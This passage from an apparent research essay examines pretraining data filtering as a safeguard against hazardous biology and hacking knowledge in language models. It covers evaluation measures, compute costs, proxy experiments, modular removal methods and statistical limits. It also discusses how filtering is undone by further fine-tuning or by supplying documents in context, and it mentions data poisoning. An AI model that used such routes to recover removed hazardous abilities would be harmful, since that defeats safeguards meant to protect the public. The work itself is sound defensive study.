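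According to AsiaOne, Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the most powerful hacking abilities available anywhere. On its own test, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, as Constantin notes. The uncut version of K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score, and the released version falls short of it. Judged by Moonshot's aim, the cuts made a real difference, though they left a very capable hacking model.

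A full assessment would also need to measure how much the removal reduces ordinary programming ability. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, but finding out whether the removal lowered that score would require testing a version with nothing removed.

### O'Brien's second thoughts

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work on *Deep Ignorance*, explained his doubts about the paper in autumn 2026. He now says it should have stressed that filtering prevents learning but is not enough for open-weight models.

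O'Brien has changed his mind about how much an AI model adds to information that an attacker already has. In 2025 he argued that the danger was limited, because someone who could connect a model to a search tool could also read the search results. He now thinks that argument relied too much on what chatbots were like at the time. He knows how to program, yet AI agents that run his experiments still help him enormously. An agent might also greatly help someone who has dangerous documents but lacks the time or skill to use them.

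O'Brien concludes that a robust safeguard must prevent a model from learning the subject and from reasoning about it when someone supplies the text. He thinks this requires new scientific ideas, not just known methods applied on a larger scale. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while, but not as models become more capable.

One reader replied that O'Brien's worry about companies relying on filtering was misplaced, because the companies that advertise it tend to release poor models. O'Brien pointed to Kimi K3.1 Pro as a model too capable to dismiss. He added that someone could plausibly accuse Moonshot of "safetywashing", because the headlines did not convey how small the measured effect was. The reader accepted that the model on display was important but expected Moonshot to eventually publish weaker weights. Another reader had seen little about filtering from open-weight developers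 and asked which companies were treating it as a robust solution.

The experiments support O'Brien's revised view better than his earlier one. The open-book results were already in the paper, and the Kimi result is at least consistent with the idea that capable models can make up for missing knowledge. His claim about companies has less evidence behind it, since Moonshot published the 81.0% score itself and didn't claim to have removed the ability.

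### What developers disclose

Companies publish so little about their filtering that it is hard to judge how much they rely on it. O'Brien and colleagues list documents from 2025 in which Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic mention filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None gives precise details of what the company removed, how much, by what method, or how it checked the result.

Moonshot's comparison is unusual because it concerns a model for public release. Maier notes, though, that the launch post gives no information about the training data, so outsiders can't tell what fraction the company removed or whether a different filter would have done better. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic give much more detail, but about experimental models of undisclosed size.

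### Four quantities to measure

The experiments point to four measures of a filter, and an automated search would have to take all of them into account.

| Measure | How researchers can test it | Finding in *Deep Ignorance* |
|---|---|---|
| Forget score | Questions on the unwanted subject | Fell to chance on the cloze test, but not on multiple choice |
| Retain score | Questions on other subjects, especially nearby ones | Little change in general ability; virology not counted |
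| Tamper resistance | The forget score after a fixed amount of further training | Still well below the unfiltered model after about 300 million tokens |
| Use of supplied information | The same questions with and without a relevant passage | High with the passage |

An automated search that used only the forget and retain scores could easily choose the wrong safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking beat filtering on the multiple-choice forget score and did similarly little harm to general ability. Circuit breaking's weakness appeared only when the researchers trained the models further.

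Someone also has to decide how to weigh the measures against each other. One option is to set a maximum acceptable loss in nearby subjects, then choose the filter with the lowest forget score after a fixed amount of tampering. The choice could depend on that amount, because a filter that holds up well against a short attack may not be the best against a long one.

Filtering barely affects a model's ability to use information supplied to it, so a search that varied only the filter could do little to change that ability. The search would also need to include safeguards such as circuit breaking. The right target also depends on how people will use the model. The developer of an open-weight model would want a low score on hazardous subjects, while a company that gives trusted biologists access to a filtered model and a database of sensitive papers would want a high one.

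## What does one experiment cost, and what can stand in for a full training run?

All four measures need a finished model to test, and training that model is most of the expense. A standard estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

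For one *Deep Ignorance* model, the formula gives 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can realistically perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, so training would take roughly 16,000 H100-hours. O'Brien and colleagues report 15,632 H100-hours, or about five days on 128 chips.

Testing the model takes much less compute. By the same formula, the paper's longest tampering attack takes about nine H100-hours. Filtering takes more chip time than you would expect from its share of the arithmetic. It used 80 H100s for a day and a half, or nearly 2,900 H100-hours. But a team can store the classifier's scores and try other thresholds without rerunning it.

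*AutoData* uses far smaller trials. To test a way of selecting data, it trains a model with 125 million parameters on 0.42 billion tokens, which takes ten minutes on one H100. It does this four times with different random seeds, because chance affects the results, so each trial takes 0.67 H100-hours. Training one *Deep Ignorance* model takes as much compute as about 23,000 such trials. Testing all 1,200 selection methods that *AutoData* generated would take about 800 H100-hours, a twentieth of one full run.

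A model that small is unlikely to know enough virology for a filter to make a measurable difference. Several substitutes fall between these extremes. The table gives the estimated cost of each for a *Deep Ignorance* model, assuming the chips always run at the same speed. Some trials start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, and their estimates exclude the training that produced it.

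| Trial | H100-hours | Trials for the cost of one full run | What it fails to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, a tenth of the tokens | 1,560 | 10 | Knowledge that takes longer to learn |
| Filtering only the 50 billion midtraining tokens | 1,420 | 11 | Keeping out knowledge from pretraining |
| Continuing from a checkpoint for 10 billion tokens | 280 | 55 | A model that never saw the subject |
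| A tenth of the parameters, 20 tokens per parameter | 40 | 400 | Abilities that appear only in larger models |
| Ten-minute model, four seeds | 0.67 | 23,000 | Almost all hazardous knowledge |

### Smaller models and shorter runs

Shrinking the model reduces computation the most because a smaller model also needs less training text. Under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model a tenth the size takes a hundredth of the computation to train. But a small model may never learn the dangerous subject, even from unfiltered data, which is why Rathi and Radford studied filtering out medical content instead.

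Shortening the run has a similar drawback, and it can also make a leaky filter look better than it is. In the billion-document example, the filter misses 50,000 hazardous documents, but a run on a tenth of the corpus would include only about 5,000 of them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious documents in a corpus, that found the number of documents needed stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow. If the same is true of hazardous documents that a filter misses, the model might learn little from the 5,000 in the short run but a great deal from the 50,000 in the full run.

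A short run can also hide some of the harm that filtering does to other abilities, because it ends before any filtered text has to be repeated. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models trained on unfiltered text overtook those trained on filtered text once the filtered text had been repeated too often. Those filters selected for quality, but a strict safety filter on a limited corpus could cause the same problem.

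Developers already use small trials to choose training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes testing each new midtraining source with smaller models and shorter runs. Half the text came from the new source and half from the mixture used in the previous large run. Such a large share makes the new source's effect easy to see, but a safety filter's effect is harder to detect because the filter removes only a few per cent of the corpus.

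Researchers can make a filter's effect larger by adding more text on the filtered subject to the training data before filtering. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar when they made academic text 30% of their midtraining data, partly to raise the unfiltered model's score on WMDP-Bio. This made the filter's effect easier to measure, but the corpus contained more science than usual.

### Starting from an existing checkpoint

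*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes microanneals, short trials in which researchers take a 7-billion-parameter model that has finished pretraining and train it on a mixture containing the data they want to test. In *Olmo 3* (2025), these trials use 5 to 10 billion tokens, and the researchers compare the result with a model trained further on web text alone. They also test whole mixtures in runs of 100 billion tokens, since sources that help separately may not work well together.

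Microanneals are useful for choosing data to add but much less useful for testing a filter, because the checkpoint may already contain the knowledge the filter is supposed to keep out. Leaving hazardous documents out of the next 10 billion tokens shows only whether the model learns more about the subject or forgets some of what it knew. Moonshot's experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro had the same limitation.

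A longer version of this trial would filter only the midtraining data. O'Brien and colleagues reported results for four combinations of filters, all of which filtered the pretraining data. They released an unfiltered checkpoint from the end of pretraining, so another team could test midtraining filtering alone using about 1,400 H100-hours. For text about AI, Tice and colleagues found that changes made only in midtraining gave most of the benefit, but that result is about the model's behaviour, not its knowledge.

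Late trials may also give misleading estimates of the effect on general ability. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares runs that introduced safety measures at different points in a 600-billion-token budget. Starting earlier seemed either to improve general ability or to leave it unchanged. The measures included rewriting text and adding examples of refusals, so the result may not apply to filtering that only deletes text.

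It makes more sense to run the trial in reverse, by starting from a checkpoint trained on strictly filtered data, adding the documents that a looser filter would let through, and measuring how much the model learns. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for this approach in models trained on protein sequences. Filtering lowered the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements of viral proteins by 0.116. Further training on the withheld data brought the filtered model to the same level as the unfiltered one.

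Language models may behave differently, since Shilov and colleagues mention evidence that adding a subject after pretraining can be less effective than including it from the start. The reverse trial also can't show how much the strict filter damaged the model's knowledge of nearby subjects, because every version starts from the same checkpoint, which already has that damage.

### Estimating a document's influence

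Another approach is to train one unfiltered model and estimate how it would have changed without a particular document. The usual tool is an influence function. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

*I*(*z*, *z*′) = ∇*L*(*z*′)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*)

where *z* is a training document and *z*′ is a test question. Each ∇*L* is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss on that text would respond to a small change in each parameter. The document gets a high score if learning it would move the parameters in a direction that also helps with the question. *H*, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how these gradients themselves change as the parameters move.

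For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, *H* would have almost 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Computing the gradients alone for every document takes about as much work as training on the whole corpus once. Sindlinger and colleagues instead scored a sample of five million sentences.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. And it estimates the effect of removing one document, whereas a filter removes many at once. If a thousand documents contain the same fact, removing all of them could have a large effect even though removing any one may change nothing.

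Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions against retraining. They chose grammatical constructions and facts, then trained models with and without the sentences that contained them. The sentences with the highest influence scores were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact. They cite earlier work in which keyword search was better than one influence method at finding text that stated a given fact.

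Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Zachary Coalson and colleagues on toxic language. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Penalising selected tokens during training instead cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten. Tokens chosen with a 160-million-parameter model also worked for larger models trained on the same corpus.

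In one setting of *DATE-LM* (2025), removing the 30 training examples that an influence-based method ranked as most unsafe made the retrained model safer than removing 30 chosen by a safety classifier. Influence scores can help researchers choose what to remove, but the evidence that they work comes from retraining. They also need a model that already has the unwanted ability. Matlin and colleagues note that these methods can find less when the model scores near guessing level, so a tiny proxy model would be of little use for studying weapons knowledge.

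### Models with removable parts

Two recent methods train a model on the dangerous subject but try to confine the resulting knowledge to parts of the network the developer can remove. One training run then produces models both with and without that knowledge.

Shilov and colleagues' method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves a small group of parameters in each layer for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on text labelled as belonging to that subject, only the reserved parameters change. On some of the text labelled as harmless, the program temporarily sets the reserved parameters to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. The whole network trains normally on all other text. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero.

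The experiment used a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Losses were converted into compute penalties to make them easier to interpret. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 38% less computation.

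| Method | Penalty on general knowledge | Penalty on subjects near biology | Penalty on biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95% |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 96% |
| SGTM | 5% | 38% | 99% |

Filtering improved the model's general knowledge because the model spent more of its training on the remaining subjects. SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter. It damaged nearby subjects less than the strict filter did, but much more than the weak one did.

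*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a related method called GRAM, which adds a small module to every layer of the network for each sensitive subject, such as virology. On virology text, the main network and the virology module run together. Training always updates the module but only sometimes updates the main network. On ordinary text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the main network works with or without it. The developer can later switch off any module.

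The main GRAM experiment used 800-million-parameter models and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM performed about as well as five separately filtered models while using a fifth of their combined training compute, and the results remained close in tests up to 5 billion parameters. In a smaller test on children's stories, GRAM's penalty was 6% on the main material and 5% on the topics it was meant to keep, while filtering's penalty was 4% on each.

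GRAM could therefore replace several filtering runs when researchers are deciding which subjects to remove. A single run with four modules gives them 16 combinations to test. They could check, for example, whether removing virology and cybersecurity together does more harm than removing either alone.

Neither method is good for comparing filters, because both partly compensate for labelling mistakes. Once the reserved parameters specialise in a subject, they also absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled text about it. Shilov and colleagues showed this by removing Spanish from a small bilingual model. When 144 million Spanish tokens had no label, the model retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 Spanish tokens.

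This is an advantage in a safeguard, but it would mislead someone using GRAM to predict how a filter will perform. When Roland and colleagues removed half the labels, the filtered model was as capable in the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model given 85% of the training. The GRAM model was only as capable as one given 60%. A researcher who used GRAM to test a classifier with poor recall would therefore greatly overestimate how well the classifier works.

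The model with the subject left in is not always a fair stand-in for an unfiltered model either. The default version of SGTM had an 85% penalty on biology even before removal, so it had never learned the subject properly. A looser version cut the penalty to 30% but removed less biology afterwards. Technical details can also have effects large enough to hide the difference between two good filters. In a single-seed test of GRAM with 200 million parameters, changing how updates were combined within a batch raised performance on the retained subject from 75% to 111% of the baseline, measured in equivalent training.

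Testing a new classifier would also require a new run, because the labels determine which parameters change during training. A possible workaround, which Roland and colleagues did not test, is to give each range of classifier scores its own module. Switching off the modules one at a time might then imitate a series of thresholds. Because the documents would all cover the same subject, though, one module could learn knowledge meant for another. Researchers would have to check the result against models trained on separately filtered data.

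## Why can a small model fail to show whether filtering worked?

A filter can only keep out knowledge that the model would otherwise have learned. A model with 125 million parameters, like those in the ten-minute trials, learns almost no virology even from unfiltered data. On a four-choice test it scores about 25% by guessing, whether or not its training data was filtered. A perfect filter and a useless one therefore give the same result, which researchers call a floor effect.

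A larger model's score can also fall to the level of guessing once the filter works, as it did when the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* lowered the cloze score to 24.4%. A filter that removed twice as much of the remaining knowledge would have led to about the same score, so this test can't rank the best filters.

### How many questions would a test need?

WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model. Suppose a small unfiltered model scores 26.5% on it, and a perfect filter would lower the score to 25%. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays by luck, is

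√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. Here it is about 1.2 percentage points. For the difference between two independent scores it is about 1.7 points, which is more than the 1.5-point drop the researcher is looking for.

By convention, a drop counts as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is 3.4 points. The perfect filter would produce a drop that large about one time in seven, and a useless filter would do so about one time in forty.

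To detect the drop four times out of five, the test would need

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

questions, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true scores and 7.85 is a constant set by the two error rates. That comes to about 13,300. Even WMDP's biology, cybersecurity and chemistry sets together have only 3,668, by the counts in *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning.

Writing that many questions would be expensive. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that an early version with 4,157 questions cost over $200,000. At that rate, 13,300 questions would cost about $640,000, more than the $476,000 computing contract for all the pretraining in *Deep Ignorance*. Training models large enough to show the effect would be cheaper. Language models can write questions for much less, but experts would still have to check them.

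WMDP-Bio's 1,273 questions are enough to show whether filtering worked on a strong model. Llama 4 Maverick scores 86.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.8 points. A perfect filter could lower that score by about 61 points, a drop large enough to see without a statistical test.

Comparing the two models question by question can reduce the noise, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't contribute to the difference between their scores. The standard error of the difference is roughly √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the share of the *n* questions that exactly one model gets right. If both models guess independently, *d* is about 38% and the standard error is still 1.7 points. If *d* is only 10%, the standard error falls to 0.9 points, and 3,500 questions would be enough. For WMDP-Bio's 1,273 questions to be enough, *d* would have to be below 4%.

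Two models trained separately from scratch are unlikely to agree that often when both are mostly guessing, unless they share a bias such as picking the longest answer. Agreement should be higher between models that start from the same checkpoint, so the method suits those trials better. It also doesn't reduce the effect of chance in training, so *AutoData* repeats each trial with four random seeds.

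### Where researchers have met the floor

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, but tested only the largest on medical exams. They had tried the exams on smaller models and found that even those trained on unfiltered data were too weak for the scores to be informative.

Broad exams can also fail to show differences between small models. In *Meta-rater* (2025), a study of ways to select training data, every model with 1.3 billion parameters scored near 25% on MMLU, about what guessing would score, regardless of the selection method. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtering raised the loss on viral proteins at every model size, but it significantly worsened predictions of the effects of mutations only in the models with 650 million and 3 billion parameters.

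The amount of training text matters as well as the number of parameters. Google's Gemma 3 4B, which is smaller than the *Deep Ignorance* models but trained on far more text, scores 52% on the harder-to-guess multiple-choice questions in WMDP-Bio, compared with 43% for the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model. On the cloze version, both score about 36%. The gap on multiple choice may therefore reflect skill with the format as much as knowledge of biology.

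A model can also score at the floor because it hasn't learned the question format. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on 122,000 multiple-choice examples, which raised accuracy on held-out questions of the same kinds from 23% to 66%. Without this step, they could easily have mistaken unfamiliarity with the format for a lack of knowledge.

A filtered model could also score low because the filter removed exam-style text along with the hazardous subject. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by further training an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, which they had first run through their blocklist. Both scores rose by about two points, and the gap between them stayed at just under ten. The filtered model's low score therefore seems to come from missing knowledge rather than unfamiliarity with the format.

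### Measuring loss instead of accuracy

Loss on text about the forget domain has no floor of this kind. It is averaged over every token in thousands of documents, so it can show small differences between small models. Rathi and Radford relied on it for all models below 1.8 billion parameters.

A filter can raise the loss without removing much usable knowledge. This is clearest with loss masking, where training ignores the model's predictions of medical tokens. The loss on medical text is then almost certain to be high, even if the model has learned some medicine from the context. Rathi and Radford therefore call the measure "privileged", and used exams and written answers as a fairer test of their largest models.

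Removing whole documents causes a milder version of the problem. A model trained without medical papers will be bad at predicting their vocabulary, abbreviations and style, as well as their facts, and the loss combines all of these.

A high initial loss can make the weaker of two safeguards look stronger. Rathi and Radford applied an unlearning method called RMU, which scrambles a model's internal representation of a subject, to an unfiltered model. The resulting model's loss on medical text was much higher than that of the filtered models, but it fell steeply almost as soon as they fine-tuned the model on medical papers. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model to match the unfiltered model.

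Researchers can instead measure the loss before and after a fixed amount of fine-tuning on the filtered-out subject. This takes little compute on a small model and works at sizes where exams are uninformative.

Loss is also an unreliable guide to whether a model can do a task. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) ranked sets of seven weak models by their loss on worked solutions to hard problems. It compared this with their ranking by accuracy, measured over thousands of attempts per problem on one test and about a thousand on the other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between the rankings was 0.33 on AIME, a mathematics competition, and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Those models came from different families. Loss should be a better guide when two models differ only in the filter,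 but that is an assumption, and loss masking is one case where it fails.

### Scoring the answers differently

A researcher can keep the same questions and record the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Suppose training raises that probability from 10% to 20% while a wrong answer stays at 30%. The model has learned something, but its accuracy on the question is zero before and after.

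*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) compares ways of testing models early in pretraining, in several languages. Answer probability was by far the most informative measure, and accuracy was the least. Cloze-style questions worked better than multiple choice, and several wordings of the prompt worked better than one. *DataDecide* (2025) reports a similar result from testing how well results from small models predict the best training corpus for a larger one. At small sizes, the probability of the correct answer, or of all the answer options together, predicted the right choice of data at least as well as accuracy in most cases.

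For safety filtering, the total probability a model assigns to all the answer options is a bad measure to use alone. *DataDecide* suggests that this total may reflect exposure to a subject, because a model trained on text about viruses assigns more probability even to wrong answers about them. A filter would lower the total simply by making the vocabulary less familiar. The probability of the correct answer partly shares this problem. Dividing it by the total would be safer, because the result comes closer to measuring whether the model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

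Cloze scoring also can't be used for every question. O'Brien and colleagues had to drop 197 from WMDP-Bio because they make sense only when the options are shown, such as those with "Both A and C" as an answer. With cloze scoring, their unfiltered model was only about 11 points above chance, which left little room to measure a drop from filtering.

Removing questions that a model can answer with guessing tricks makes a score easier to interpret, but it can also make the test less sensitive to the effect of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 such questions from WMDP-Bio. The strong filter lowered accuracy from 73% to 49% on the removed questions, but only from about 43% to 35% on the remaining 868.

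A likely explanation is that some of these questions do require knowledge. If only one of four statements about influenza is true, a model that knows about influenza can choose it without reading the question. The filtered model's 49% is still far above chance, so some of these questions can also be answered through shortcuts that don't require that knowledge. From sampling error alone, I estimate that the effect of the strong filter is more than six standard errors on the full test and fewer than four on the reduced one. It makes sense to report both sets when comparing two filters, but only the reduced set can support a claim that a model knows nothing.

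### Changing the corpus or the subject

Another way to get scores high enough to show whether filtering worked is to enrich the corpus, as O'Brien and colleagues did with academic text. Rathi and Radford trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, because even their largest model did badly on medical tests after training on ordinary FineWeb.

A filtering threshold chosen on an enriched corpus may be wrong for the real one, because enrichment changes both the classifier's precision and the number of hazardous documents it misses. In the billion-document example, the classifier's precision was below 9%. If enrichment raised the hazardous share of the corpus from 0.1% to 1%, its precision would rise to 49%, and it would seem to do much less damage to neighbouring subjects for each hazardous document removed. It would also miss ten times as many hazardous documents in a corpus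 of the same size.

A harmless proxy domain avoids the danger of handling weapons material, and it can be a subject that small models do learn. Rathi and Radford used medicine and got a clear result at 1.8 billion parameters, where filtering lowered scores on Indian and American medical exams to about chance.

But medicine is easy to measure partly because it is so common on the web, whereas hazardous knowledge is rare and specialised. A narrower proxy, such as the diseases of one crop, would be more realistic, but a small model would probably know so little about it that the floor effect would return.

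WMDP is itself a proxy, because its questions leave out sensitive and export-controlled information. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. A medical exam given to a small model therefore measures the danger that the filter is meant to reduce even less directly than WMDP does.

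### Giving the model hints

The newest remedy, from November 2026, makes the test easier by a controlled amount. Van Adrichem and colleagues give small models enough help to score above the floor, measure how accuracy rises with both help and model size, and use the pattern to predict how a large model will do without help. They vary the hint level, *H*, in three ways:

- **Truncation** puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, and *H* is the fraction shown.
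- **Masking** shows the whole solution with some words blanked out at random, and *H* is the fraction left visible.
- **Logit mixing** lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token. Both models give every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the program adds *H* times the teacher's logits to the smaller model's.

For truncation and masking, the researchers first remove the final answer from the solution so the model can't copy it. At *H* = 0, the model takes the original test.

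They then fit one formula to all the models at all the hint levels:

accuracy = max(*F*, *B* + (*A* − *B*) × σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃))

*C* is the base-10 logarithm of the computation used in training, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. *F* is the floor, *A* and *B* are the upper and lower limits of the curve, and the three β values set its position and steepness. Because *C* and the help *H* are added together inside the curve, raising *H* by one unit has the same effect as multiplying the training computation by 10<sup>β₂/β₁</sup>. To forecast a large model's score, the researchers use its *C* and set *H* to zero.

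The main test used Delphi, a scaling ladder of models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without hints, every model trained with fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> operations scored between 0.5% and 2%, while the largest model, trained with 10<sup>23</sup> operations, scored 25.9%. With logit mixing, and using only the models trained with up to 10<sup>20</sup> operations, the formula predicted the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models' unhinted scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. Adding models trained with up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations only reduced that error to 12 points.

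That is a forecast across a thousandfold increase in computation. For comparison, one *Deep Ignorance* model took about 314 times as much computation as the largest model in the fit, by O'Brien and colleagues' count, which includes calculations repeated to save memory.

The method's forecasts from different choices of small models were off by 3.3 points on average when the researchers trained several seeds at each size, but by 10.2 points with the ladder's original runs, most of which had a single seed. Truncation and masking worked less well on this ladder because a weak model can't make much use of a partial solution. Under truncation, the models below 10<sup>22</sup> operations never scored above 12%, even when given everything but the final answer.

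### Would hints work for hazardous knowledge?

Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try hints on safety tests, though they think this is worth trying. There are several reasons to expect problems with a test like WMDP-Bio.

A mathematics problem takes many steps, so a hint can supply some and leave the rest to the model. But many WMDP questions depend on a single fact. If a hint contains that fact, the model only has to read it, and if it doesn't, the hint may not help at all.

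Suppose the hints gave away the answers to half the questions. The small models that scored 26.5% and 25% would then score 63.25% and 62.5%. Both scores are far above the floor, but the gap between them would shrink from 1.5 points to 0.75. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that hints like this can't improve a forecast, because anyone could calculate the hinted score from the unhinted one. A useful hint has to bring out differences that the original test doesn't show.

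Filtering makes choosing a hint harder, because the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered well once the prompt contained the relevant abstract. A strong hint would close the gap between a filtered and an unfiltered model and make the filter look useless. Hints about neighbouring facts might work better. For example, a hint could explain how a family of viruses copies its genes and leave the model to supply the detail the question asks for. Someone would have to test whether such hints distinguish models that know different amounts.

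Logit mixing needs a teacher that knows the hazardous subject, and it could hide part of a filter's effect because the teacher has more influence on a less confident model. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models at *H* = 1. When the two models ranked different tokens first, the teacher's choice ranked first after mixing 51% of the time with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, but only 37% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter one. A filtered model would probably be less confident on hazardous text than an unfiltered one, so the teacher would help it more at the same *H*. Rescaling the teacher's logits to match the smaller model's reduced the problem for Qwen2.5, but the researchers tried this only on AIME.

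The worked solutions are also sensitive. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers had leading AI models write ten correct solutions to each problem, then rewrite them without the answer. Doing the same for WMDP-Bio would produce 12,730 explanations of facts close to bioweapons work. Each question was designed to be harmless on its own, but a large set of clear explanations might not be. For a test of truly dangerous knowledge, the solutions would amount to a manual, and the models might refuse to write them.

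Forecast error also limits how well a researcher can judge a filter. The researcher would need one forecast for the filtered model and one for the unfiltered model, and each would be off by perhaps 3 points. Chen and colleagues measured a drop of only 2.9 points, and the four filters in *Deep Ignorance* were within 3 points of each other. Some of the error might cancel out if both forecasts were wrong in the same direction, but nobody has measured how much.

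Hacking looks better suited than biology to testing with hints. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that for tasks with many steps, a hint could replay part of a successful attempt and let the model finish it. A small model that could never break into a network from the outside might manage the last step, and researchers could see whether filtering made that less likely. Developers would need to protect the recorded attacks, but those who run such tests already have them.

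### Checking the test before comparing filters

A researcher can check in advance whether a measure is useful at a given model size by training two small models, one on unfiltered data and one on data filtered with a threshold so low that almost nothing about the subject remains. If the measure can't distinguish these two models, it can't rank the filters in between. Repeating both runs with new seeds shows how much of the difference is due to chance. *Signal and Noise* (2025) applies the same reasoning to ordinary benchmarks. It predicts which ones are useful at small scale from the ratio of the spread between models' scores to the random variation in those scores.

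On present evidence, the best test depends mostly on the model's size. For models with a few hundred million parameters, it is loss on the forbidden subject and related subjects, measured before and after brief fine-tuning. Answer probabilities on easy questions about a proxy domain are a useful addition. At around 2 billion parameters, exams in a common subject such as medicine start to work if the models have practised the format. WMDP-Bio has given clear results at about 7 billion parameters, and a smaller model trained on much more text might also give them.

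Skipping the check would be especially harmful in an automated search. If an agent tried 20 useless filters on the small model that scores 26.5%, the best would be expected to score about 24.2% by luck alone, lower than the 25% expected from a perfect filter.

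## Do results from small models hold for large ones?

A developer who chooses a filter by testing it on small models makes three assumptions: that filtering will still work on a large model, that the filter that did best on the small models will also do best on the large one, and that the same threshold will still be right. The evidence for the first assumption is fairly good, at least up to a few billion parameters. There is less evidence for the second and very little for the third.

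### Does filtering still work as models grow?

Three teams have trained scaling ladders with and without filtering.

| Study | Parameters | Subject removed | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Medicine | About 20 tokens per parameter |
| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion | Cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp | About 20 tokens per parameter |
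| *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* | 8 million to 3 billion | Viral proteins | 315 billion tokens at every size |

In all three, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew.

Rathi and Radford measure this gap as a compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. They estimate the unfiltered model's compute from the unfiltered ladder. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000 for token removal and about 30 for document filtering.

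At 20 tokens per parameter, computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal therefore predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. With document filtering, where the slowdown is 30-fold, the equivalent unfiltered model has about 330 million. The smallest model in the ladder has 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending the unfiltered trend below the measured range, while the 30 figure does not.

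A filtered model would need more extra computation to catch up with an unfiltered one than the 7,000-fold slowdown suggests. If the unfiltered models' loss falls in proportion to *C*<sup>−α</sup> and the filtered models' loss in proportion to *C*<sup>−β</sup>, where *C* is computation, a filtered model would need 7,000<sup>α/β</sup> times the computation of an unfiltered model of the same size to match it. Rathi and Radford found that β is smaller than α on medical text. If β were half of α, the filtered model would need 49 million times the computation.

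The difference also showed in written answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged about a tenth as many answers to medical questions correct with token filtering as without it. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The model trained with document filtering correctly listed contaminated food, along with several wrong causes.

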